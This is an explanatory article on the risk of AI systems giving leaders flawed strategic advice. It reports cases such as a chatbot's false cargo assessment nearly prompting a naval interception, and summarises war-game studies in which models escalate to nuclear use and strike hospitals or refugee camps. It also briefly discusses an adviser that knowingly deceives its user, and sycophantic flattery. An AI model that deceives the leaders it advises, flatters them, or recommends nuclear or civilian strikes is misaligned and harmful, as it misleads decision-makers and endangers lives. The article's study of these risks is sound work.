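# Flawed strategic advice from AI to decision-makers during the transition to advanced AI

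## What is the risk of flawed strategic advice from AI?

Flawed strategic advice from AI occurs when an AI system honestly gives wrong advice on a consequential choice and a person in power follows it. The system does what its user wants and the user still makes a bad decision, so the risk differs from that of AI that escapes human control or AI that criminals use. The concern is greatest for the years in which AI comes to do most of the world's intellectual work, because leaders will face many unprecedented choices and will have an AI to ask.

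Suppose a head of government has signed an agreement with a rival state to limit the training of the most powerful AI systems. Intelligence reports on the rival are ambiguous, so the head of government asks an AI whether the rival will keep the agreement. The AI replies with a clear, well-organised memo that puts the chance of cheating at 90%. Nobody has lied and the AI has followed its instructions, but the rival in fact intends to comply. The head of government withdraws and orders a crash programme, the rival responds with its own, and within months neither side can return to the agreement.

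The system in this example is an AI adviser, which is an AI that gives a judgement or recommendation on request and leaves the person who asked to decide whether to follow it. Strategic advice is advice on a consequential choice whose outcome depends on how other actors respond and may take years to show. Help with a software bug doesn't count, since the programmer can test the fix the same afternoon. The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most intellectual work.

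An adviser is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims it holds at 80% come true 80% of the time. The memo's 90% would be well calibrated if rivals cheated in nine of every ten cases to which the system gave that figure. Nobody can check this for treaties about advanced AI, because there are too few of them. The question is also out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples on which developers trained or tested the system, so the system's good answers on trade law are little reason for the head of government to trust its answer here.

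Some leaders already consult chatbots in their work. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect AI to play a part in almost all of the world's most important decisions as it improves. They illustrate how much an adviser could matter with two past decisions that depended on one person. Gorbachev repeatedly refused to use military force as the Soviet Union broke up, despite pressure from hardliners. Churchill refused to negotiate with Hitler after the fall of France, though some around him made a strong case for talks. A persuasive memo from a trusted AI adviser might have changed either decision.

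### From a question to a disaster

Bad advice does lasting harm only if five things happen: the leader asks for advice, the answer is wrong, nobody catches the error, the leader acts on it, and the act cannot be reversed. The chance of all five is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the probabilities multiply.

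| Step | Weaker adviser | Abler adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The leader asks | 50% | 90% |
| The answer is wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Nobody catches the error | 50% | 80% |
| The leader acts on it | 60% | 90% |
| The act cannot be reversed | 10% | 10% |
| All five, per decision | 0.3% | about 0.65% |

The more capable adviser is wrong half as often, but the risk per decision more than doubles because people consult it more, check it less and follow it more readily. Its error rate would have to fall below about 4.6% to bring the risk per decision below the weaker adviser's. Over 200 such decisions, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake is about 45% with the weaker adviser and 73% with the more capable one. If every ministry relies on the same model, the errors will not be independent, and several may happen at once.

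The second column is deliberately unfavourable. Someone who expects more capable AI to expose errors as well as make them might put 20% in the third row instead of 80%. The total would then drop to about 0.16%, roughly half the weaker adviser's. Much of the disagreement about whether better AI solves the problem is therefore about how the values in the middle rows would change, and each could rise or fall.

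More capable AI almost certainly makes the first step more likely, since people take more questions to a system that has served them well. Greater capability should also make wrong answers less common, though perhaps by less in strategy than in other areas. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, points out in a comment on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* (2026) that AI becomes superhuman where developers can supply plenty of data or feedback, as in games and mathematics, and lags in philosophy and long-horizon strategy.

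Whether anyone would catch the error is harder to predict. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on, though protocol required him to. The report was an honest error, and one sceptical person stopped the sequence at its third step. Evidence from ordinary workplaces is less reassuring. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes products that encourage users to mistake a polished answer for a correct one, even as accuracy improves. It also cites research on service workers, who skipped checking AI output mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. A head of government has staff whose job is to pay attention, but they also have deadlines, and they can't check a memo on a rival's intentions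 by looking up a simple fact.

Acting on the advice may even be reasonable, because a leader who ignores a better-than-human adviser will make more mistakes on average. Human advisers also err, so the AI's advice should be compared with the decision the leader would have made without it. Lange (2025) asks when people should defer to AI that is more accurate than human experts, and warns that blind deference can mean relying on hidden errors or biases. An AI that improves the average decision can still add to the danger if its rare errors affect irreversible decisions.

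The last step depends mostly on the situation. Withdrawing from a treaty and launching a crash programme is hard to reverse, whoever recommended it, and the transition may bring more such choices with less time for each. An adviser still has some influence, since it can point out which options keep others open.

### Honest mistakes and other dangers

A worse possibility is that the AI has aims of its own and writes the same memo, saying the rival won't comply, when it knows the rival will. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, calls this misalignment, meaning that the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper distinguishes this from mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. Its example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and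 burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

Deceptive advisers and honest but mistaken ones need different remedies. A deceptive adviser knows a better answer than the one it gives, so methods that draw out what a model knows would help. They would not help with a mistaken adviser, which has no better answer to draw out. Some advisers are hard to classify. Shah and colleagues define "knowing" broadly enough to include a learned, instinctive bias, and an adviser that flatters leaders because its training rewarded flattery is a borderline case.

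A developer or an attacker might also have planted the bias. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* warns that AI companies have an incentive to train away any concerns their models might raise about AI development. A government might detect this by asking a model from a company without the same motive. This check is less useful against an unintentional error, because several companies' models may share it if they were trained on much the same text.

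Misuse is a different risk because the advice may be excellent, as when a general who wants to stage a coup gets a sound plan for it. More accurate advice makes honest errors rarer but misuse more dangerous.

DeepMind's approach gives honest error the least attention of these dangers. Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave it out of scope. They reason that mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should reduce AI mistakes about as well as it reduces human ones. They still list four remedies: more capable AI, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, "shields" that verify that an action is safe, and staged deployment.

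Testing an AI before relying on it is easier for a power grid than for government strategy. Engineers can put a grid controller through thousands of simulated faults before connecting it. A government dealing with a particular rival or treaty has no comparable set of trials, and no instrument can certify that a withdrawal is safe. Keeping AI out of decisions with extreme stakes would work, but those are the decisions on which a worried leader most wants a second opinion.

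### The argument from unforced errors

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Lukas Finnveden, Forethought, 2024) makes the case for treating mistaken judgement as a central danger. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and AI for epistemics is work on AI that helps people and institutions form accurate beliefs. Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over but many underestimate the chance that it will. If their beliefs about that chance were reasonable and well calibrated, Finnveden's estimate of the probability of takeover would more than halve. An estimate of 20%, for instance, would fall below 10% even without technical progress in controlling AI.

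Finnveden extends the argument to human extinction. Almost nobody in power wants it, and Finnveden strongly suspects that those who don't want it could stop the few who do. Finnveden sees even the risk from deliberate brinkmanship as largely the result of error, because countries that all knew how dangerous it was could probably find a better way to settle their disputes.

The estimate is one person's judgement, not based on a model or data set. It covers leaders' beliefs from any source, so it does not measure how much harm bad AI advice would do, but it does suggest how much the quality of that advice could matter. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) says that AI could keep decision-makers from catastrophic errors caused by a lack of information or understanding. It also says that people may trust a poor tool too much, because it is hard to say what good reasoning looks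 like in many fields, and that they may keep trusting an early, flawed system after better ones exist.

### Would leaders race even if they saw the danger?

Finnveden assumes that leaders who understood the risk would act differently. One objection is that they might understand it and race anyway, because stopping alone means losing. MacAskill and Davidson treat a version of this as the main argument against their own position. They concede that market forces and the leadership's priorities will affect how much computing power a company devotes to safety far more than an AI's advice might. But they reply that leaders often start without settled goals, and that markets put little direct pressure on how an AI behaves in rare events such as a constitutional crisis.

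*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) formalizes the objection. It models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of existential catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Their incentives cause the race, so better advice to each firm would not be enough to end it. Remedies that help in some versions of the model include industry consolidation, regulation of resources, and mechanisms that let firms make binding commitments.

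Other assumptions put belief back at the centre. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) models two sides that each choose to build superintelligent AI or to pause. If both pause, each gets 0. Winning the race is worth W, and losing it costs as much. Doom, which falls on both, is worth D, a large negative number, and *q* is the chance that the winner fails to align its AI. Against a rival that pauses, building is worth (1 − *q*)W + *q*D, which is more than 0 only while

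*q* < W / (W + |D|).

Below that threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is better off building, no matter what the other does. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does too. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both estimated the probability of doom at 10% or more.

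In a stag hunt, the best choice depends on whether the other side will comply, which is what the head of government asked the AI. If W is 1, D is −9 and *q* is 20%, pausing is the better choice when the chance that the rival also pauses is above about 44%. A leader who correctly puts that chance at 90% keeps the agreement, but one who believes the memo puts it at 10% and builds, so two states that both wanted to stop end up in a race. This simple model assumes that both sides face the same odds and fear doom equally, and a state that fears defeat more than doom would behave differently. But it shows that incentives and bad advice can jointly explain a race, because the incentives determine how much damage a wrong answer can do.

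The wider dispute is between mistake theory, which explains bad outcomes by people's errors about how to get what they want, and conflict theory, which explains them by people wanting different things. Both views appear in the comments under Wei Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of neglected problems in AI risk that Dai has tried to make understandable to others, including leaders and their future AI advisers. One commenter had lost faith in the whole approach, and argued that companies do not want AI that is aligned with people in general, because it would hurt them in the market, and would refuse even a finished solution. In the commenter's view, a lab leader who became worried enough to slow down would face pressure from investors, lose the job, or lose to competitors. The commenter proposed reducing the power of the big AI companies from outside instead.

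Another participant answered that loss of control is a special case, because the heads of the leading labs would die or lose everything along with everyone else and so would gladly take a solution. Dai was uncertain between the two theories and thought the answer might depend on unsolved questions in ethics, because if everyone would ultimately converge on the same values, today's conflicts are themselves mistakes. In practice, Dai works mostly on the mistake side. Dai also doubted that spreading power more widely would help, since the average person is probably no easier to interest in these problems than the head of a lab.

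One way to sort cases is to ask whether the leader would have acted differently with a correct belief. The head of government with the treaty would have, as would a company chief who thinks takeover is impossible, but a firm in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' larger market would not. Many real cases will be mixed, because interests shape beliefs. Finnveden accepts that political and self-serving pressures distort what people think today and will not go away on their own, but thinks people often choose the truth when someone presents it clearly enough.

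An AI adviser could in principle do that, if it recognises the problem itself. Dai suspects that some important safety problems are hard for even leaders' advisers to grasp. Dai argues that decision-makers should therefore assume such problems exist, and treat it as very risky to make a momentous choice about AI based only on the dangers they already understand.

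## Do leaders already ask AI about war and policy?

Leaders already ask AI about war and policy, and a handful of cases are public. In the most prominent case, US President Donald Trump reportedly asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, and ordered the capture the following month. Much of the other known use is more mundane, such as a minister looking up a definition, or below the level of strategy, such as a military system proposing targets.

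These uses carry different risks. A leader who has an AI draft a speech supplies the substance and can check the draft against it. A summary may omit something important, but the leader can still read the original. A leader who asks for a prediction or an assessment gets a new belief, often one they can't check, but still makes the decision themselves. According to the published account, Trump asked for a prediction. Asking "what should I do?" delegates more of the decision, because the AI must also weigh the leader's aims against the risks.

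### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

*What Trump Has Built*, a Time magazine profile (Cortellessa 2026), reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, came to the Oval Office for a secret meeting in December 2025, and that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok replied that Maduro was a repressive ruler whom most people disliked, and that many in Venezuela would probably celebrate if he fell. US forces seized Maduro in early January, and celebrations broke out in the streets. Officials told Time that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard 2026) reprints the passage.

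The account of the conversation comes only from that unnamed official. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), from a small news site about AI, notes that Time printed no response on the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI. Time repeated the account four weeks later in Cortellessa's *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (2026), with the same sourcing.

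Some later coverage went further than Time's, including a headline that said Grok had encouraged the capture. In Time's account, Trump asked about the public reaction and Grok predicted one, but Trump did not ask for a recommendation and Grok did not give one. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs, and in August 2025 his government had doubled its reward for information leading to Maduro's arrest, to $50 million. A president in that position might ask because he has real doubts, because he wants another argument for a plan he already likes, or because the chatbot's owner is showing it to him. A discouraging answer would have had little chance of stopping the raid unless he had real doubts.

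### Why one correct prediction says little

Grok's answer was correct but limited, and almost any informed person would have given it. Nearly eight million Venezuelans had left the country, and the opposition's published tallies from the 2024 election showed Maduro losing by more than two to one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little an easy success should count. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Grok is a reliable adviser on foreign affairs or an unreliable one. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a reliable adviser would get this question right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 85%. After one correct answer, the probability that Grok is reliable is

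0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%.

The observer started at 50%, so the success raised their estimate that the adviser is reliable by three points. They would need about 20 such successes in a row to reach 90%. A harder question is more informative. If a reliable adviser answers correctly 70% of the time and an unreliable one 35%, one success raises the estimate to 67%, and four in a row raise it above 90%.

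The prediction was also hard to disprove because "many" doesn't specify a number. A few large crowds would confirm it, and so would celebrations abroad. In their account of the aftermath, two members of Congress mention exiled Venezuelans celebrating in the United States. The mood was also hard to judge from social media. MCAC's *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026), circulated by an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland, describes a flood of AI-generated images of the capture and misleading videos of Venezuelans celebrating. Public figures including Trump and Musk shared such material.

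A president weighing the operation also needed to know who would govern afterwards, whether the army would obey them, how long the United States would have to stay involved and how other governments would respond. These questions mattered more to the operation's success than whether people would cheer. Hours after Trump announced that the US would "run" Venezuela, Tarabay (2026) reported uncertainty over what that meant and who was in charge. More than six months later, Trump said the country wasn't ready to vote, according to Associated Press' *Trump says Venezuela is 'not ready yet' for elections* (2026). Trump regards the result as a success that brought Venezuela under Washington's influence. The celebrations don't settle whether he is right, since crowds in Baghdad also cheered when Saddam Hussein's statue fell in April 2003, and the American occupation faced an insurgency within months.

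A chatbot that tends to agree with its user might have given Trump the same answer even if the truth had been different. To test for this, someone could ask how the operation was most likely to fail, or repeat the question as if they opposed the raid. Time doesn't report whether anyone in the room did either.

Other successful predictions are limited as evidence in the same way. According to Fortune (2024), Rhombus Power, a US intelligence contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. That was a harder prediction than Grok's and deserves more credit. But to know whether events the company rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time, a client would need to see all the forecasts it made at that level, including any of wars that never happened.

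Chatbots also failed on a much simpler question about the same raid. On the morning of Maduro's capture, WIRED asked several of them why the US had invaded Venezuela. ChatGPT's free version replied "That didn't happen", according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. This shows how firmly a chatbot can deny an event that is too recent to be in its training data, though it isn't evidence about Grok, which is a different product.

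Trump's conclusion may matter more than the prediction. A leader who decides that a chatbot is ingenious after one easy success will probably consult it more often and follow its advice more readily on hard questions.

### The dispute over the records

Chatbot transcripts would help show whether leaders ask AI about war and policy. On 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump asking the White House to preserve them. Their letter, published by House Judiciary Democrats (2026), relies on the law governing presidential records, under which the United States owns material that the president and close staff create or receive in their official work. Raskin and Garcia argue that this includes prompts and the chatbots' replies. They named Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked for a briefing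 by 11 November.

They gave three reasons for concern. First, Trump had consulted Grok, but not Congress, about Venezuela. Second, officials might be putting sensitive plans into an unsecured private system, in this case one owned by Musk, who has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's main backers. Third, a chatbot's designers can skew its answers, as Grok's users saw in July 2025, when it praised Hitler after Musk had it changed to be less "politically correct". Deliberate skewing is a different danger from unintended errors, but the same transcript would show signs of both.

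A White House official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. This leaves open whether the White House counts chatbot prompts as required records, and whether anyone kept the conversation with Grok. If Trump was using Musk's device or account, xAI may have the only copy.

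In Britain, by contrast, New Scientist used a freedom of information request in March 2025 to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts to appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. Only the question about small businesses bears on policy. Kyle's department said the tool did not replace officials' advice, a claim readers could judge from the prompts.

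Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, volunteered to the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. These questions come closer to asking what to do than anything in Kyle's history. His spokesman said that Kristersson did not put sensitive information into the chatbots and used them only for a rough idea. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that relying on AI for simple things leads to overconfidence in it. Kristersson did not name any decision that a chatbot's answer had changed.

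### Armed forces

Militaries use AI far more, mostly for questions about how to fight. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. Simulating scenarios could include strategic advice, depending on what the staff ask, but the command declined to discuss the systems it was using against Iran.

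In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a tool meant to help planning staff at the Indo-Pacific and European commands develop and compare plans. That October Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he was using a chatbot to work on how he made decisions affecting his soldiers. He was talking about readiness and the habits of good command, and did not say that he had asked it about fighting North Korea.

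The Defense Department can also adopt new models quickly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an unnamed official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That is enough time to test how well a model summarises documents, but not to learn how its strategic judgements turn out.

American forces used the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform built by Palantir, to help find targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department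 official, told O'Connor that systems like Maven produce targets without addressing whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If Feldstein is right, the software worked as intended, but commanders mistook its success at finding targets for evidence that they were winning the war. O'Connor doesn't report that anyone asked an AI whether to start the war.

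The clearest case of AI contributing to a near-disaster involves a Chinese ship. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the manifest of a Chinese vessel in the Middle East, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). According to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), the analyst's report said the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the military, and American forces prepared to intercept the vessel. Officials called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

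In this case, forces moved because of the AI's answer. The mistake was easier to find because the answer was an assessment of fact, and officials could recheck the evidence about the cargo. They would have had much less evidence to check if the analyst had asked what China intended. The error reached commanders inside an ordinary intelligence report, and officials discovered the chatbot's part in it only as the operation was getting under way.

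In another case, nobody caught a targeting error before two American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war, killing at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite the article's title, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts contributed to the strike, as well as overreliance on AI. There is no evidence that a chatbot recommended the strike.

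Military chatbots sometimes give answers that commanders would not want. After US forces attacked a boat and then killed two survivors of the first strike, someone asked a chatbot available to military staff about such an order. It answered that the order was "unambiguously illegal", and a military source got a similar answer, according to Futurism's *Strike One*. Both asked after the attack, and nothing suggests that the officers who gave the order had asked a chatbot about it.

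### AI companies

The heads of AI companies have the best models and the most practice with them, but have said little about using them for strategy. Satya Nadella of Microsoft published some favourite prompts in August 2025. In one, he asks the company's assistant to check engineering progress, pilot results and risks, and give the probability that a product will launch on time. The estimate takes judgement, but Nadella will know within months whether it was any good. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the economist Tyler Cowen later that year that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, but this was an ambition rather than current practice. Neither has said whether a model advised them on how fast to build more powerful AI or whether to slow down if rivals did, the decisions that matter most for the transition.

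### What stays hidden

We can't tell from these cases how often leaders rely on AI or how often it misleads them. The ship case became public because four people talked to CNN, and the Grok conversation because an official talked to Time. Anonymous sources tend to come forward with dramatic stories, so typical use is probably less alarming than these cases suggest. It is probably also more common, because an aide can ask a chatbot a question, rewrite the answer and give it to a leader in a memo under the aide's own name.

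Even a full set of transcripts would not establish what caused a decision. Trump's would show how he phrased the question and whether Grok mentioned any risks, but not what he would have ordered if he had never asked. Advice against acting is even harder to trace. If a chatbot persuaded a president not to order a raid, reporters would have no raid to investigate, whether the advice was right or wrong.

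## What do AI models recommend in simulated wars and crises?

Leaders' conversations with chatbots are mostly hidden, so researchers put AI models into invented crises and record what they choose. In simulations with many turns, models tend to escalate as the crisis goes on, but how far they go depends heavily on the set-up. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in every English-language run of one experiment but chose to use them in fewer than 2% of its answers in another.

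### How a crisis simulation works

Many later experiments build on the design in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). One language model plays eight nations, each with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation reads a summary of the world and picks from 27 actions, ranging from opening peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. A language model then describes the consequences, which the nations read before they act again. The researchers track whether the crisis is escalating by scoring each action, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

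Rivera and colleagues ran five models through three starting situations, which were a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all of the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

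Those results are out of date because developers have since replaced all five models. Newer experiments have used the same method to test more capable systems.

### Nuclear crises played to the end

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. To imitate the confusion of war, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more severe, and notified only the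 side that had made the move.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing badly.

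GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called the model restrained, perhaps too restrained. Payne suspects that its training rewarded cautious language and so taught it to avoid escalation until defeat looked certain, but has no access to the OpenAI training data needed to check this. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference.

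The rules explain part of the escalation. On each turn, territory shifts towards the side that took the more forceful action, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. A side that makes a concession therefore loses territory at once and gets nothing definite in return, whereas a real leader might trade a concession for a ceasefire or the removal of missiles. This makes it less surprising that the models made no concessions in 21 games, though they didn't try even a small one when the information they had showed that they were heading for nuclear war.

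The games also tested how well the models predict a rival's actions, a skill that matters directly for advice. The models were fairly accurate in open-ended games but sometimes badly wrong near a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It noted that desperation might change that, but predicted only a demonstration of nuclear force. GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won. A leader who read only Claude's forecast would not have learned of the danger Claude had noted.

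### Asking for a recommendation

Payne's models ran their countries themselves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts models in a position closer to an adviser's. Two international relations scholars wrote 151 short scenarios, and eight models chose a recommendation for the state concerned from a fixed list. The researchers varied the state and some of the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

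In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM). Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

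The advice also changed often, which is more worrying for anyone relying on it. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, though only the order of the options had changed. A leader who asked once wouldn't know that another answer was likely. Repeating the question would expose this problem, but consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious or correct. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

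The models' recommendations also depended on which country they were advising. Averaged over all eight models, the rate of nuclear recommendations was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The differences could reflect prejudice absorbed from training data, or they could be sensible, since some states do rely on early nuclear threats to deter a stronger enemy. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't distinguish between these explanations. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response had a smaller effect. The version that mentioned a strategic strike increased the nuclear rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and made no significant difference for the other five.

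A model's caution in a crisis was also a poor predictor of whether it would support treaties. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it recommended against cooperating with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM recommended against cooperating 72% of the time, while ERNIE recommended cooperating 59% of the time. The head of government wondering whether to stay in a treaty on AI training might therefore get opposite advice from two models of similar general ability.

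*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also used models as advisers and got far more recommendations to launch. The adviser serves a country called Alpha in the last round of a game against Beta, which has no nuclear weapons. If Alpha launches a nuclear strike, it wins at once, with no possibility of retaliation. In the prompt, the leadership expects a win, and there is no mention of civilians or ethics. In one version, Alpha is already winning by a wide margin, so launching only makes the win certain. Four of nine models, including GPT-5.2, still recommended launching in all 30 English runs of that version.

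GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never recommended using nuclear weapons when answering Jensen and colleagues' questions, but they did so in more than half of the runs of every English version of Touchent's game. Because the models were the same, the difference must come mostly from the task. Touchent's prompt describes an academic exercise in game theory, defines success as winning and removes every downside of launching, so a model that launches is arguably answering correctly. Touchent chose the game format because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. Still, a staff officer who described a real crisis only in terms of objectives, force ratios and the need to win would be writing a similar prompt.

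Language also affected some of the results. In the version where Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. To separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning, Touchent told the model which language to think in. With an English prompt, it recommended launching 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral cost and the loss of life, which the prompt did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings has shaped the associations of the Japanese words. Language made little difference for the four models that nearly always recommended launching.

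### Strikes on civilians

Tests that ask a model single questions can miss behaviour that develops during a long crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' simulation to study which targets models choose. The same model played all six nations, which fought an air war over 14 turns and chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

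Gemini struck at least one purely civilian site, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 17% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Llama in 67%. Even Llama averaged only about 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, or 1.4% of the 252 actions in each one (six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns). But the laws of war forbid any such strike, and the models could have chosen military targets from the menu instead.

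The models also tolerated more harm as the simulations went on. Drinkall assigned an expected death toll, based on three real incidents, to each kind of civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station that serves both soldiers and civilians. The average expected toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These rough estimates are better for comparing strikes than for predicting casualties. But the trend suggests that a model that gives careful answers at the start of a war might become less careful after days of updates about enemy attacks.

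### The same gamble in sport and in war

Six months before publishing the nuclear tournament, Payne had reported that models were very reluctant to escalate. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested them for the pattern described by prospect theory, the finding that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Five models made decisions in business, careers, sport and international disputes. In each case they had a safe option, a moderate risk and a long shot, all worth the same on average:

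1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points.

A decision-maker who cared only about average points would have no reason to prefer any of the three. The results for a championship game and a maritime crisis show how much the setting mattered.

| Option | Sport, behind | Sport, level | Maritime crisis, facing a loss | Maritime crisis, facing a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8.0% | 88.8% | 24.2% | 54.6% |
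| Moderate risk | 6.4% | 10.4% | 75.0% | 45.4% |
| Long shot | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% |

In the sports scenario, models whose team was behind chose the long shot, an all-out attack, 85.6% of the time. In the maritime crisis, the long shot was to escalate. But across three English-language international disputes, the models chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions.

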